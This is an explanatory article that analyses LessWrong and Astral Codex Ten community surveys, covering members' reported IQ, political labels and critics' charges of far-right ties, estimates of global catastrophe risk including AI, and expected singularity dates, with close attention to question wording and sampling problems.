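An average IQ of 120 to 130 fits this evidence best. The SAT conversion, the 126 from iqtest.dk and Alexander's 128 all fall in that range. The average could be much below 120 only if the people who skip these questions were far less able than those who answer, and the 2012 comparison showed no sign of that. It could be 135 or more only if remembered scores were barely inflated, but Greenberg's respondents were off by 17 points.

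Average reported IQs in the recent censuses are 35 to 37 points above the general population's average of 100. On this estimate, 20 to 30 of those points are real, which would put the typical respondent in about the top 10% of the population, possibly the top 3%, but not the top 1%.

Readers of Alexander's blog probably fall in a similar range. The Astral Codex Ten comment about childhood norms also estimates that they would average between 120 and 130 if everyone took a proper test. For later research, Alexander planned either to use only reliable tests and cut off scores above 135, or to subtract 10 to 15 points from the scores his readers reported. The same subtraction would lower the IQ figure from the 2024 census to between 122 and 127.

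## What are the respondents' politics, and why is this disputed?

Most respondents to the LessWrong census call themselves liberals, libertarians or social democrats. In 2024, 82% of those who answered the question chose one of these three labels, while thirteen people (5.0%) chose "conservative" and three (1.2%) chose "reactionary". Journalists and other critics have described the community as friendly to the far right for more than a decade, and its defenders often reply with figures like these. The two sides are partly arguing about different things, because a survey counts what people call themselves, while much of the criticism concerns whom the community tolerates or what a few prominent members write.

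### The labels since 2009

| | 2009 | 2012 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who chose a label | 138 | 1,155 | 165 | 493 | 258 |
| Liberal | 38.4% | 36.0% | 27.3% | 32.3% | 36.4% |
| Libertarian | 45% | 30.3% | 33.9% | 25.2% | 27.5% |
| Socialist | 12.3% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 6.3% | 2.7% |
| Social democrat | – | – | 16.4% | 22.3% | 17.8% |
| Conservative | 4.3% | 3.0% | 1.8% | 2.0% | 5.0% |
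| Reactionary | – | – | 1.8% | 1.2% | 1.2% |

A dash means the label is missing from that year's results. The 2012 percentages include the 30 people who skipped the question, which lowers each figure by at most one percentage point.

Libertarians were the largest group in 2009, with 62 of the 138 answers that Alexander could classify. *Survey Results* also lists 53 liberals, 17 socialists, 6 conservatives and no communists. Alexander could not classify the other 28 respondents, some of whom sent what he called manifestos. By 2012 libertarians had fallen to 30%, behind liberals, and they have made up between a quarter and a third of respondents in the later censuses in the table.

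Libertarians came first again in 2022, beating liberals by 56 to 45. With 165 answers, a lead of eleven can easily arise by chance between two equally popular labels. Screwtape instead blamed a mistake in the form, suspecting that it had split the vote by letting people write in their own label. Liberals led in 2023, when the write-in option was gone, and Screwtape took that as confirmation. Chance is a better explanation, because only ten people ended up under "other" in 2022, and libertarians would still have led by one if all ten had picked "liberal".

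Small numbers also explain most of the apparent rise in conservatives, from 2.0% in 2023 to 5.0% in 2024. Their number rose only from 10 to 13, but about half as many people answered the question in 2024, so their share more than doubled. If both censuses had been random samples, a gap this large would occur by chance two to four times in a hundred. But with eleven labels to compare, one of them was fairly likely to change this much by chance, and the 2024 census reached a different mix of people. The 2024 figure is also close to the 4.3% of 2009. Reactionaries stayed at 1.2% in both years, although their number fell from six to three.

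### How the menu shapes the answers

The early censuses offered five political labels: liberal, libertarian, socialist, conservative and communist. From 2011 the form gave an example of each. The example for "liberal" was the US Democratic Party, and the one for "socialist" was the Scandinavian countries, with high taxes and a lot of redistribution. People who favored Danish-style policies therefore counted as socialists. In *2012 Survey Results*, 326 people chose "socialist", a share more than twice that of 2009.

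The examples on the survey form could change which political label people chose. One LessWrong user, a libertarian socialist, picked "socialist" in 2011 because the form tied "libertarian" to its American, free-market meaning. Without the examples, the user would have picked "libertarian".

In 2014 Alexander replaced "socialist" with "social democrat", and 38.9% of respondents chose the new label. Liberals fell to 27.7%, from 36.0% in 2012. The two left-wing labels together had 63.5% in 2012 and 66.6% in 2014, so the results do not show a sudden move to the left. Alexander noted in *2014 Survey Results* that the broad groups had hardly changed. Recent forms offer both "socialist" and "social democrat", without the old examples, and few people now choose "socialist".

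These forms have no label for centrists, although they have one for syndicalists, who want trade unions to run the economy. In 2023 a separate box let people describe their politics in their own words. Seventeen wrote "centrist", more than the number of conservatives that year, and another sixteen wrote "none". Any of them who also answered the main question had to pick a label that didn't suit them. When the organisers included "moderate" in a longer list, 56 people chose it in 2014 and 67 in 2016.

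The longer lists also show that "libertarian" covers two rather different groups. *2016 lesswrong diaspora survey analysis part four politics 2* breaks down 1,515 people by affiliation. The largest group was the 245 left-libertarians, who typically combine a strong belief in personal freedom with concern about economic inequality. There were 237 social democrats, 217 progressives and 190 plain libertarians. On the short list, a left-libertarian has to choose between "libertarian" and a left-wing label, and either choice leaves out part of their politics.

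The word "liberal" also means different things in different countries. To an American it means someone on the moderate left. In much of Europe it suggests support for free markets, and in Australia the Liberal Party is the main conservative party. Half of the respondents live outside the United States, so some of the "liberals" may not be on the left. Screwtape looked at only the Americans and found a larger share of social democrats and a smaller share of libertarians than in the whole sample. This was surprising enough that Screwtape checked the query for a mistake. The result suggests that the Americans are, if anything, further left than the other respondents.

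For Americans, party registration avoids the problem of vocabulary. In 2016, 358 respondents were registered Democrats, 72 were Republicans and 26 belonged to the Libertarian Party, while 451 had registered with no party. The 2022 census had 36 Democrats and 2 Republicans. Democrats outnumbered Republicans five to one in the first survey and eighteen to one in the second, though two more Republicans would have halved the second ratio. In both surveys, conservatives are scarce by party registration as well as by political label. The figures also show that most people who call themselves libertarians have not joined the Libertarian Party.

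### Opinions on particular issues

A label says little about what someone thinks of immigration or the minimum wage. Alexander therefore asks his readers about issues directly. The form for the *SSC Survey* describes the two ends of each scale, such as "should be stricter" and "should be more open" for immigration. On a five-point scale the midpoint is 3. Slate Star Codex's *SSC Survey 2017 Results* (2017) gives these averages:

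| Issue | Average (1–5) | A higher score means |
|---|---|---|
| Gay marriage | 4.5 | should be legally recognised |
| Immigration | 3.5 | fewer restrictions |
| Feminism | 3.3 | a more favourable view |
| Minimum wage | 2.9 | should be higher |
| "Human biodiversity" | 2.7 | a more favourable view |
| Global warming | 2.0 | more sceptical |
| Donald Trump | 1.7 | a more favourable view |

These readers were socially liberal, fairly open to immigration, lukewarm about feminism and undecided on the minimum wage. They strongly disliked Trump.

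"Human biodiversity" is its supporters' name for the belief that races differ genetically in socially important ways, above all in intelligence. The average rating of 2.7 is only slightly unfavourable. Respondents were far more hostile to Trump than to this belief, which their political labels would not have suggested. This result gives critics stronger evidence than any of the survey findings on party or ideology.

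The average is still hard to interpret because it can hide a split between firm opponents and firm supporters. It is also unclear what a favourable view of human biodiversity would be. The 2016 LessWrong census included the same topic, and readers of the results argued about this. Some took it as a question of fact. One pointed out that it appeared in a list of political positions, where people might read "pro" as support for racist policies. Another suggested asking separately whether the claim is true and whether people want it to be true.

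Readers also noticed that answers on the topic correlated closely with political affiliation, which one of them took as a sign of bias on a factual question. Views on abortion matched affiliation less predictably. Even the few neoreactionaries and fascists favoured legal abortion, and the conservatives supported it less than the fascists did.

Alexander's survey also had a left–right scale from 1 to 10. The average was 4.55, slightly left of the 5.5 midpoint. About 59% of readers chose 4 or lower, 9% chose 5, and 32% chose 6 or higher, a much larger share than identified as conservative in any LessWrong census. The surveys reached different people, but the difference in their questions must also explain some of the gap. A libertarian who would never choose the label "conservative" still has to pick a number on the scale, and many would pick one slightly right of the middle.

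For comparison, Alexander paid a hundred online workers in the United States and Britain to fill in nearly the same survey. They averaged 4.5 on the left-right scale, about the same as his readers' 4.55. They were somewhat keener on Trump and feminism, and somewhat less keen on immigration and gay marriage. The only difference of more than one point was on the minimum wage, which almost all of the workers wanted to raise. A hundred people can't represent two countries, but the similar averages are a reason not to treat 4.55 as a sign of an unusual group, even though the readers' views on individual issues are unusual.

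LessWrong respondents' average answers on specific issues are just as close to the middle. On five-point scales in 2014, where 5 was the most positive view, they averaged 3.14 on whether taxes should be higher, 3.21 on the minimum wage and 3.15 on social justice. The 2023 survey included twenty statements to agree or disagree with, contributed by a user named tailcalled. Respondents averaged 3.2 on the claim that a "woke culture" had taken over academia and was suppressing dissent; at least a quarter agreed and at least a quarter disagreed. They averaged 2.8 on whether pay and job statistics show there is still a lot of sexism. About 65% of the labels chosen that year were liberal, social democratic, socialist, green or communist, so plenty of respondents on the left must have given answers that many other left-wingers would dislike.

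### Compared with effective altruists

Effective altruists are a useful comparison because many LessWrong users are also effective altruists. In the 2024 EA Survey, 70% of respondents placed themselves on the left or centre-left, 7.3% called themselves libertarian and 4.5% were on the right or centre-right. In the 2024 LessWrong census, about 63% chose one of the left-wing labels, from "liberal" to "communist", and 6% chose conservative or reactionary.

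The EA Survey gives centrists a separate category, so a difference of a few points between the surveys is not strong evidence that the communities differ. The gap in libertarians is more meaningful, since they are nearly four times as common on LessWrong. By this comparison, LessWrong's politics are distinctive mainly for their libertarian wing, while its right is about as small as effective altruism's.

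### What the critics say

Neoreaction is an anti-democratic movement that developed on blogs in the late 2000s. Its best-known writer is Curtis Yarvin, a programmer who wrote under the name Mencius Moldbug. Yarvin has proposed replacing elected governments with states run like companies, each under a chief executive with full control.

The press picked up the link with LessWrong in November 2013, the month that year's census opened. In *Geeks for Monarchy*, a TechCrunch article, Klint Finley wrote that readers might already have come across neoreactionaries on Hacker News and LessWrong. Michael Anissimov, a prominent neoreactionary, had been media director of Yudkowsky's research institute. Yudkowsky replied in the comments that Anissimov's political blog had nothing to do with LessWrong, and that LessWrong had always stood for the values of the Enlightenment. A month earlier, Alexander had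 published a very long rebuttal of neoreaction, *The Anti-Reactionary FAQ*.

The best-known version of the charge is *Silicon Valley's Safe Space* (2021), Cade Metz's New York Times article about Slate Star Codex. Metz acknowledged that Alexander had denounced the neoreactionaries, but wrote that he had also given them a platform, partly because his list of recommended blogs included the work of the neoreactionary writer Nick Land. Metz also wrote that Alexander had aligned himself with Charles Murray, co-author of *The Bell Curve*, a book known for its claims about race and IQ. In *Statement on New York Times Article* (2021), Alexander answered that he had agreed with Murray about poverty, and that Metz had made this look like agreement about race.

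Later reporting has focused on events rather than blogs. In June 2024 Jason Wilson and Ali Winston reported in the Guardian that Lighthaven, a venue in Berkeley run by the organisation behind LessWrong, had hosted conferences with speakers whom they linked to eugenics and scientific racism. People from the prediction-market site Manifold organised one of these, the forecasting conference Manifest, and chose its speakers, so LessWrong's role was to provide the venue.

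Alexander gave critics new material in January 2025 with *How to Stop Worrying and Learn to Love Lynn's National IQ Estimates*. The psychologist Richard Lynn published extremely low average IQs for some African countries, and many researchers reject his data. Alexander defended the estimates as plausible. He argued that poor health, nutrition and schooling could explain a great deal, so someone could accept the numbers without believing in a genetic cause. Readers' views of the post will depend largely on whether they think such a discussion can be innocent.

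The connection to the technology right has become more complicated. Peter Thiel, the investor who later backed Trump, was an early donor to Yudkowsky's institute and gave it more than a million dollars. He also invested in Yarvin's software company. But in October 2025 the Washington Post reported on private lectures in which Thiel warned of an Antichrist who would halt technological progress, and named Yudkowsky and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg as examples. Thiel and Yudkowsky are now opponents on whether to stop the development of superhuman AI, the question Yudkowsky cares about most.

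### Testing both sides against the surveys

Rationalists are not mostly right-wing, and the surveys are good enough to show it. Conservatives have been a tiny group under every set of labels used since 2009. Trump is also unpopular among Alexander's readers. Astral Codex Ten puts the share with a favourable view of him at 7.4% after the 2024 election, up from 4.3% the year before, although just under half of American voters had voted for him. People who dislike the right may be more willing to fill in the forms, but that bias would have to be enormous to hide a right-wing majority.

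The number of neoreactionaries needs more care. Defenders can say that there have been very few of them:

| Census | Label on the form | People |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Reactionary | 40 |
| 2014 | Neoreactionary | 29 |
| 2016 | Neoreactionary | 28 |
| 2022 | Reactionary | 3 |
| 2023 | Reactionary | 6 |
| 2024 | Reactionary | 3 |

In 2016, the 28 respondents were 1.8% of the 1,515 people in the table of affiliations. Dividing by all 3,083 people who took the survey gives only 0.9%, because it includes people who don't appear in the table. The published 2013 share of 2.4% is also too low, because it counts the quarter of respondents who skipped the question. Among those who answered, the share is 3.3%.

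These percentages are small, but remarkably high for a movement that most people had never heard of in 2013. On that year's long list of labels, reactionaries outnumbered conservatives by 40 to 16, and in 2014 neoreactionaries outnumbered them by 29 to 23. The list had several other options for people who were vaguely on the right, so this doesn't mean there were more reactionaries than conservatives in the ordinary sense. Finley was right that a visitor to LessWrong might run into neoreactionaries, since forty people are enough to keep an argument going on a forum.

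The true number could be higher or lower. Some reactionaries may have hidden an unpopular opinion, even in an anonymous survey. Some people who chose the label may have been joking, and the group is small enough to fall within Lizardman's constant, the share of survey respondents who give absurd or insincere answers. One write-in from 2024, "specifically me-led monarchist", was probably a joke. The drop from about 2–3% to 1.2% is consistent with neoreactionaries having left for their own sites, but it is weak evidence because each recent census had only three to six of them.

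A survey also gives the same weight to someone who never posts and someone who posts every day. In 2017, readers of Alexander's blog who never commented averaged 4.5 on the left–right scale. The average rose with each step in how often people commented, reaching 6.3, clearly on the right, for those who commented many times a week. Only 45 of the 5,335 people were in that group.

Alexander concluded from this that the comments as a whole probably still leaned very slightly to the left, because the most active group was so small. This underrates how much such people write. If each of the 45 people in that group left just five comments a week, they would produce 225, compared with 54 from the 54 people who commented about once a week. The comment section could then have been well to the right of its readers. On average, readers rated the comments as exactly balanced, although liberals tended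 to see a conservative bias and conservatives a liberal one.

In the 2025 survey, 86% of respondents wanted no jail time for a first-time shoplifter, and 66% wanted a month or less for someone caught for the tenth time. Most wanted the police to leave a homeless encampment alone except to arrest people who harassed others, in some cases with psychiatric confinement for the mentally ill. These results were again surprising, because Alexander had the impression that commenters demanded harsher punishment whenever he wrote about crime. A journalist who judged the readers by the comments would have badly misjudged their views. But the comments are what the public sees, and survey results would do little to reassure a newcomer who found the comments unpleasant.

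Alexander's choice of topics may also affect who reads his blog. In 2017, people who had read it for more than two years averaged 4.7 on the left–right scale, and those who had read it for less than a year averaged about 4.3. Alexander guessed that he had gained some extra conservative readers when he wrote more about the far right. The difference is small, but it fits part of Metz's complaint, since even a hostile discussion of neoreaction brings some of its sympathisers to the site.

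Political labels also don't show what people believe about race. A registered Democrat who supports gay marriage and open borders can also think that genes explain racial gaps in IQ scores, and the near-neutral average on "human biodiversity" suggests that some of Alexander's readers do. One LessWrong commenter cited the site's libertarians and its belief in evolutionary psychology to explain why liberals saw it as reactionary. Both can make a site look right-wing to people on the left, even if its members don't vote for the right. Defenders who quote the 1.2% figure for reactionaries therefore answer only part of the charge. Outsiders may also be unable to check the most contested answers, because the public ACX file lacks some of the political questions.

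Finally, the surveys provide little evidence about hospitality to neoreactionaries, which is what Metz actually alleged. The published results contain no question on whether respondents would let a neoreactionary speak. The closest is a 2024 question about which political identity people find hardest to empathise with. Of the 215 who answered, 48 chose communists, 47 reactionaries, 37 Social Darwinists and 22 conservatives, while only 7 chose liberals. But someone can find reactionaries hard to empathise with and still think they should be free to post, speak at a conference or appear in a list of recommended blogs. Many rationalists would defend that tolerance on principle, though many of their critics would consider it the problem.

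## How likely do respondents think a global catastrophe is, and what part does AI play?

In the 2024 census, the median respondent put the chance that a disaster will kill more than 90% of humanity before 2100 at 30%. The equivalent figure was 20% in 2011, 2012 and 2014. In 2014, 2022 and 2023, the organisers asked for the chance that no such disaster would happen, but the results posts list the medians (80%, 70% and 65%) under "Global Catastrophic Risk", which suggests the opposite.

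### What counts as a catastrophe

Alexander's *2011 Survey Results* words the item as "Humanity will make it to 2100 without a catastrophe killing >90% of us". Any cause counts, so a respondent who expects a nuclear war can give the same answer as one who expects AI to kill everybody.

One reader of the 2012 results pointed out that the census's definition of catastrophe differs from what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls an existential risk, the permanent loss of humanity's potential. A plague that killed 95% of people would count in the census even if the survivors later rebuilt and colonised the galaxy. A disaster that killed 5% but stopped humans from ever settling beyond Earth would be existential in Bostrom's sense but wouldn't count in the census. An AI takeover that left most people alive wouldn't count either.

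If every respondent is consistent, the 30% is therefore only an upper limit on their median estimate for extinction by AI before 2100. Extinction by AI is one of the disasters the question covers, so a consistent respondent can't think it more likely than all of them together. The median for extinction by AI could be far lower than 30%, and the question leaves out anything that happens after 2100.

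### The heading and the sentence

The chance of catastrophe is 100% minus the chance of survival. The first and third quartiles swap in the conversion, because the respondents most confident of survival give the lowest chances of catastrophe. The figures in the last two columns of this table are converted this way for every year except 2024, when Screwtape reversed the question.

| Census | Label in the results | Published mean | Published quartiles | Mean chance of catastrophe | Quartiles |
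|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | No catastrophe | 67.6 | 50, 80, 90 | 32.4 | 10, 20, 50 |
| 2012 | No catastrophe | 71.1 | 55, 80, 90 | 28.9 | 10, 20, 45 |
| 2014 | Catastrophe | 72.1 | 55, 80, 90 | 27.9 | 10, 20, 45 |
| 2022 | Catastrophe | 59.2 | 30, 70, 88.25 | 40.8 | 11.75, 30, 70 |
| 2023 | Catastrophe | 57.6 | 30, 65, 80 | 42.4 | 20, 35, 70 |
| 2024 | Catastrophe | 38.7 | 10, 30, 65.25 | 38.7 | 10, 30, 65.25 |

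The 2014 label is almost certainly wrong. The quartiles that year were identical to those in 2012, when the label was "No catastrophic risk". If both labels were right, the typical respondent's estimate of the chance of catastrophe would have risen from 20% to 80% in two years.

The correlations in *2014 Survey Results* also suggest that the column holds the chance of survival. Alexander found it weird that people with a high figure for catastrophic risk were less likely to hold the views that the Sequences argue for. They agreed less with the mission of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky's organisation for preventing an AI disaster, and gave less money to it and to its sister organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality. The correlations were weak, at −0.17 and −0.13. If the figure is actually the chance of survival, the pattern makes sense, because people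 who think survival less likely tend to donate more.

The same mistake may explain a result from 2011, when Alexander reported that people who believed in high existential risk were also more likely to believe in aliens. He said the same result had puzzled him in 2009. One reader suggested that if aliens exist but haven't spread between the stars, something may destroy civilisations at about our stage, and it still lies ahead of us. But in the 2014 data, belief in aliens correlates (at 0.12) with higher numbers in the mislabelled column, which mean a higher estimated chance of survival. Alexander may have misread the column in 2011 too, in which case the pattern the reader was explaining didn't exist. Correlations this small can also change sign from one sample to the next.

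The answers for 2022 and 2023 are more doubtful. *2022 Survey Results* lists them under "Global Catastrophic Risk", and Screwtape used that heading again the next year, above a question that still asked about reaching 2100 without a catastrophe. Someone who read only the heading would have given the probability of a catastrophe instead of the probability of avoiding one. Screwtape noticed the clash while writing up the 2023 results, and in the same passage listed this as a question to repeat every year in exactly the same form.

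In 2024 Screwtape fixed the problem by adding "NOT" to the question, so that it matched its heading. The form now asked for the probability that "the human race will NOT make it to 2100 without any ...". The median answer was 30%. Because the new wording contained two negatives, a LessWrong user asked whether the question could be phrased without any.

That result shows that most respondents must have followed the sentence rather than the heading in 2023. On that reading, their median estimate of the chance of catastrophe fell from 35% to 30% in a year. If they had followed the heading, it would have fallen from 65% to 30% for no obvious reason. The match isn't perfect, so a minority may have followed the heading. Assuming that opinion didn't change between the two censuses and that everyone understood the 2024 version, the 2023 mean is what we would expect if about one respondent in six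 had followed the heading. The difference between the two means is also small enough to be due to chance, even if nobody had.

### Has the worry grown?

On the converted figures, the median was 20% in all three of the early censuses in the table, and has been 30%, 35% and 30% since 2022. Taking the labels at face value would wrongly suggest that fear rose sharply between 2012 and 2014 and fell sharply between 2023 and 2024. The mean did fall from 42.4% in 2023 to 38.7% in 2024, but this is too small a change to interpret. Two random samples of this size from a population whose views hadn't changed would differ by at least that much about one time in seven.

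The rise since 2014 is much larger, and it is larger still when one allows for the calendar. As Screwtape noted, the end date is fixed, so each year that passes leaves less time for a disaster. A person who thought in 2011 that there was a 20% chance of catastrophe by 2100, spread evenly over the years, was assuming a risk of about 0.25% a year. By the end of 2024 the same person should have said about 17%. An answer of 30% implies nearly 0.5% a year, almost double. (Few respondents can really think the risk is spread evenly, least of all those who expect advanced AI within decades.)

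Estimates have risen among the most pessimistic respondents but not among the most optimistic. The most optimistic quarter put the risk at 10% or less in the early censuses and again in 2024. The lowest estimate in the most pessimistic quarter was 45% in 2012 and 2014, and between 65% and 70% in the three recent censuses. The standard deviation has grown from about 26 points to 31. The 2024 median therefore describes few people well, since a quarter of respondents think a catastrophe is fairly unlikely and another quarter think it will probably happen.

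Respondents who misread the question would produce much the same pattern. If a quarter of the 2014 answers are reversed, so that 10% becomes 90%, the mean is about 39% and there is a long pessimistic tail, which is close to what Screwtape found in 2024. A quarter seems too many, since the 2024 question's heading and wording no longer conflicted and its "NOT" was in capitals. But double negatives do confuse people, and a smaller number of mistakes would explain part of the rise.

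Part of the rise probably also comes from changes in who answers. After the 2011 census, a LessWrong user combined karma, time in the community and how much of the Sequences people had read into one measure of commitment. Among the 822 people in the analysis, the more committed thought humanity less likely to reach 2100 without a catastrophe. Recent respondents are more committed, at least in how much they have read. The share who had read all or nearly all of the Sequences was 28% in 2014 and 41% in 2024. If the 2011 pattern still holds, this difference would raise the estimated risk of catastrophe even if nobody changed their mind.

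Concern has probably grown, though by how much is uncertain. These answers can't establish whether AI is the reason. A pandemic and a major war in Europe also came between the large censuses of the 2010s and the recent ones.

### Which catastrophe?

The early censuses asked about the causes of a catastrophe. In 2012, Alexander asked respondents to pick from a list the disaster "most likely to wipe out greater than 90% of humanity" before 2100. "Unfriendly AI" is Yudkowsky's term for a powerful AI whose goals conflict with human welfare. The percentages here are of everyone who took the survey, including people who skipped the question.

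| Most likely catastrophe | 2011 | 2012 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic | 17.8% | 23.0% | 20.6% |
| Unfriendly AI | 16.5% | 13.5% | 16.2% |
| Nuclear war | 13.9% | 13.1% | 15.9% |
| Environmental collapse | 13.3% | 14.5% | 14.5% |
| Economic or political collapse | 12.3% | 11.6% | 10.0% |
| Natural pandemic | 8.2% | 8.4% | 7.5% |
| Nanotechnology | 4.2% | 4.1% | 3.1% |
| Asteroid strike | 4.2% | 3.6% | 4.3% |

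Respondents chose engineered pandemics most often in all three surveys, ahead of AI by only 14 votes in 2011, but by 112 in 2012 and 66 in 2014. AI came second in 2011 and 2014 and third in 2012, always with a total close to that of nuclear war or environmental collapse. In 2014 it received 244 votes to nuclear war's 239. If Alexander had combined the two kinds of pandemic into one option, it would have drawn between 26% and 31% of respondents, far more than any other.

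This surprised people on a forum whose founder had spent years warning about AI. One reader said the 2011 results didn't look good for the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called. More than 38% of respondents had read at least three quarters of the Sequences, but fewer than 17% named AI. The reader wondered whether the institute had explained the problem badly or whether the crowd was wiser than the institute. Another replied that if 83.5% had named AI, people would have taken it as proof of groupthink.

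By one reader's count, respondents in computing answered about the same as everyone else, with 14.4% naming AI and 23.7% naming engineered pandemics. Commitment to LessWrong mattered more than working in computing. In the 2011 analysis of 822 people, those with stronger ties to the community were more likely to choose AI.

The answers to the two questions can't be multiplied to get the chance respondents gave an AI catastrophe, because a share of votes isn't a share of the risk. In 2014 the mean chance of catastrophe was 28%, and 16% of respondents named AI, but that doesn't mean they put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 4 or 5%. If every respondent thought an engineered pandemic had a 10% chance of killing most of humanity and AI had a 9% chance, AI would get no votes. AI could also get votes from people who consider every disaster on the list very unlikely, since they still have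 to pick one.

People thought the problem deserved work despite its low rank. In 2014, 1,412 respondents rated their agreement with MIRI's mission at an average of 3.9 out of 5, and at least a quarter gave it a 5. They rated the organisation's effectiveness lower, at 3.2.

The results of the 2022, 2023 and 2024 censuses include no such ranking. All three rankings in the table predate Covid, ChatGPT and the war in Ukraine, any of which could have changed the order. AI has probably moved up since then, given how much of the forum is now about it.

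### What they think of AI itself

In the 2023 census, the LessWrong team asked whether it had been good for the world that the site had become "extremely heavy" in AI alignment content over the previous three years. (Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want.) On a scale from 1 (no) to 10 (yes), the 452 people who answered gave an average of 6.7.

| Rating | People | Share |
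|---|---|---|
| 9–10 | 95 | 21% |
| 7–8 | 176 | 39% |
| 5–6 | 90 | 20% |
| 3–4 | 72 | 16% |
| 1–2 | 19 | 4% |

Most respondents approved of the AI posts, but one in five chose 4 or lower. The question was about benefit to the world, and some people who approve of the posts don't want to read them. Screwtape, for example, skips most of them. When respondents were asked for the best and worst things about LessWrong that year, "AI content" was a common answer to both. The ratings come only from people who still used LessWrong or neighbouring sites, so anyone who had left because of the AI posts was unlikely to see the survey.

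In the same census, 84% of respondents said LessWrong's overall effect on the world had been good, and 2.5% chose "actively evil". About 74% were on the positive side of the AI scale. The two questions have different answer options, but respondents seem a little less sure about the site's turn to AI than about the site itself.

Three of tailcalled's statements in the 2023 census also concern this subject. Respondents rated each from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree). One was that claims of the world ending soon are always exaggerated. The average rating was 2.6. At least half of respondents chose 1 or 2, but at least a quarter chose 4 or 5.

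Respondents disagreed much less about what AI can do. The claim that AI can't replace designers because computers lack creativity averaged 1.5, and of the twenty statements, only the claim that the moon landing was faked scored lower. Respondents mostly agreed that teaching will have to incorporate AI, with an average of 3.9. Believing that AI is capable removes one common reason for dismissing the danger, but it is a much weaker belief than thinking AI will kill people.

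Despite worries about AI, 59% of respondents in 2024 used language models such as ChatGPT at least daily, and only eight of 262 had never used one. The most common use was writing or debugging code.

The censuses contain very little about policy, and the results from 2022 to 2024 include no question about whether governments or companies should slow AI down. A user named denkenberger posted a "Poll on De/Accelerating AI" in August 2025, which LessWrong's index of surveys lists with 13 points and 38 comments. The call for that year's census got 70 points. A poll that received so little attention is a poor guide to the forum's opinion, because its voters were only the people who noticed the post and cared enough about the subject to open it.

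## When do respondents expect the singularity?

The median respondent to the 2024 census expected the singularity in 2040, about fifteen years away. In 2011 the median answer was 2080, nearly seventy years away. The median dropped sharply between the 2016 and 2022 censuses.

| Census | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | People who gave a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | – | 2067 | – | – |
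| 2011 | 2050 | 2080 | 2150 | – |
| 2012, 2013, 2014 | – | – | 2150 | – |
| 2016 | after 2042 | after 2060 | 2150 | – |
| 2022 | 2035 | 2042.5 | 2060 | 135 |
| 2023 | 2033 | 2040 | 2060 | 397 |
| 2024 | 2032 | 2040 | 2060 | 201 |

The entries for 2012 to 2016 come from Screwtape's later comparison of the surveys. The two limits in the 2016 row come from Screwtape's observation that the 2022 median was earlier than the 2016 lower quartile and the 2022 upper quartile was earlier than the 2016 median.

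The upper quartile was 2150 in five consecutive censuses. Screwtape suspected a faulty query, but checked some of the old results posts and found the same number. The most likely cause is rounding, since hardly anyone answers with a year like 2147. If enough people pick 2150, opinion can shift a fair amount without changing the quartile, so a steady quartile is weaker evidence of steady opinion than it seems. The same may now be true of 2060.

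Readers in 2011 also worried that the catastrophe question, which mentions the year 2100 and came before the singularity question, might have led people to answer 2100. According to *2011 Survey Results*, Alexander swapped the order after 104 responses and found no significant difference between the answers before and after. This is only mildly reassuring, because he used a t-test, which compares means, and in the same passage he called the mean for this question useless. Unless he removed the most absurd answers first, the test had little chance of detecting a difference.

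The dates given in the early surveys count against the common suspicion that people place great technological changes just inside their own lifetimes. The median respondent in 2011 was 25 and would have been 94 in 2080, about nineteen years past their life expectancy by one reader's calculation. The suspicion is harder to dismiss now, because the median respondent in 2024 was 31 and would be 47 in 2040.

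### Why the mean is useless

The mean predicted singularity year in the 2024 survey was 2676.9. When Screwtape removed the eight answers that were in the past or after 3000, the mean fell to 2062.4. The median and both quartiles did not change.

The 2023 answers are a better warning against relying on the mean, because their mean of 2050.8 looked sensible. It did so only because absurdly early answers partly cancelled absurdly late ones. Removing six answers that were in the past raised the mean to 2071.3, and then removing eight answers of 2500 or later lowered it to 2058.6.

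Cleaning the data doesn't really solve the problem, since someone has to choose the cutoff, and Screwtape acknowledged that a different choice would have changed the result slightly. In 2024 a cluster of people answered 2500, which was below the cutoff of 3000, and each of them raised the mean by about two years. Even without jokes, the mean would be later than the median, because a sincere answer can be centuries in the future but can't be more than a few years early.

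### The people who leave it blank

Respondents who expect no singularity are told to leave the question blank, so the quartiles describe only those who expect one or who named a year anyway. In 2024, 78 of the 279 respondents (28%) gave no year, compared with 27% in 2022 and 29% in 2023.

Many of the people who gave no singularity year had stopped filling in the form or skipped a question they found too vague. The 2024 catastrophe question drew 236 answers, 35 more than the singularity question. About 35 people may have left the year blank on purpose, but the data don't show whether they doubted a singularity would happen or were indifferent to the question.

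Suppose all 78 people who left the question blank expected no singularity. Counting them as "never" would move the median to the 140th of 279 answers, which still falls between 2040 and 2060. The upper quartile would have no date, because more than a quarter of respondents would be in the "never" group. Even in this worst case, a typical respondent would expect the singularity by about the middle of the century, but it would no longer be true that three quarters expect it by 2060.

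Respondents who doubt that the singularity will happen, but still give a date, can read the question in two ways. Suppose someone thinks there is a 40% chance it never happens. They might give their best guess for the year assuming it does happen, which might be 2040. Or they might give the year by which they think there is a 50% chance it will have happened. That year has to cover five sixths of the outcomes in which the singularity happens (50% out of 60%), so it falls after 2060 if their dates are spread out like those of the 2024 respondents. Two people with identical beliefs can therefore give answers more than twenty years apart. Respondents to an early census argued about this ambiguity, and at least one had used the second method.

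The Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford, had already used a better design in 2011, when it surveyed people at a conference on the impacts of advanced AI. According to AI Impacts' *FHI Winter Intelligence Survey*, it asked them for the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level machine intelligence, assuming no global catastrophe halted progress, and let them answer "never". The median answers were 2028, 2050 and 2150.

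This format includes doubters and makes clear what a date means. It also shows how unsure each person is, which a single year can't. The typical attendee thought human-level AI might come within two decades or take more than a century, and many census respondents who write "2040" may be just as unsure.

### Did people change their minds, or did different people answer?

Screwtape favours the obvious explanation for the fall after 2016, which is that AI improved and people noticed. DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself chess and Go in 2017, language models advanced quickly after that, and ChatGPT was already out when the "2022" census opened. In Screwtape's account, the singularity went from a problem for your grandchildren to something that might happen in your lifetime.

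There is also some evidence for the other possibility, that nobody changed their mind and different people took the survey. Elo's 2016 survey drew people from many sites, while the much smaller 2022 census reached only those who saw a post on LessWrong. They were probably more committed to the community than the average 2016 respondent. In the reader's analysis of commitment under *2011 Survey Results*, more committed people expected the singularity sooner and were less likely to leave the question blank.

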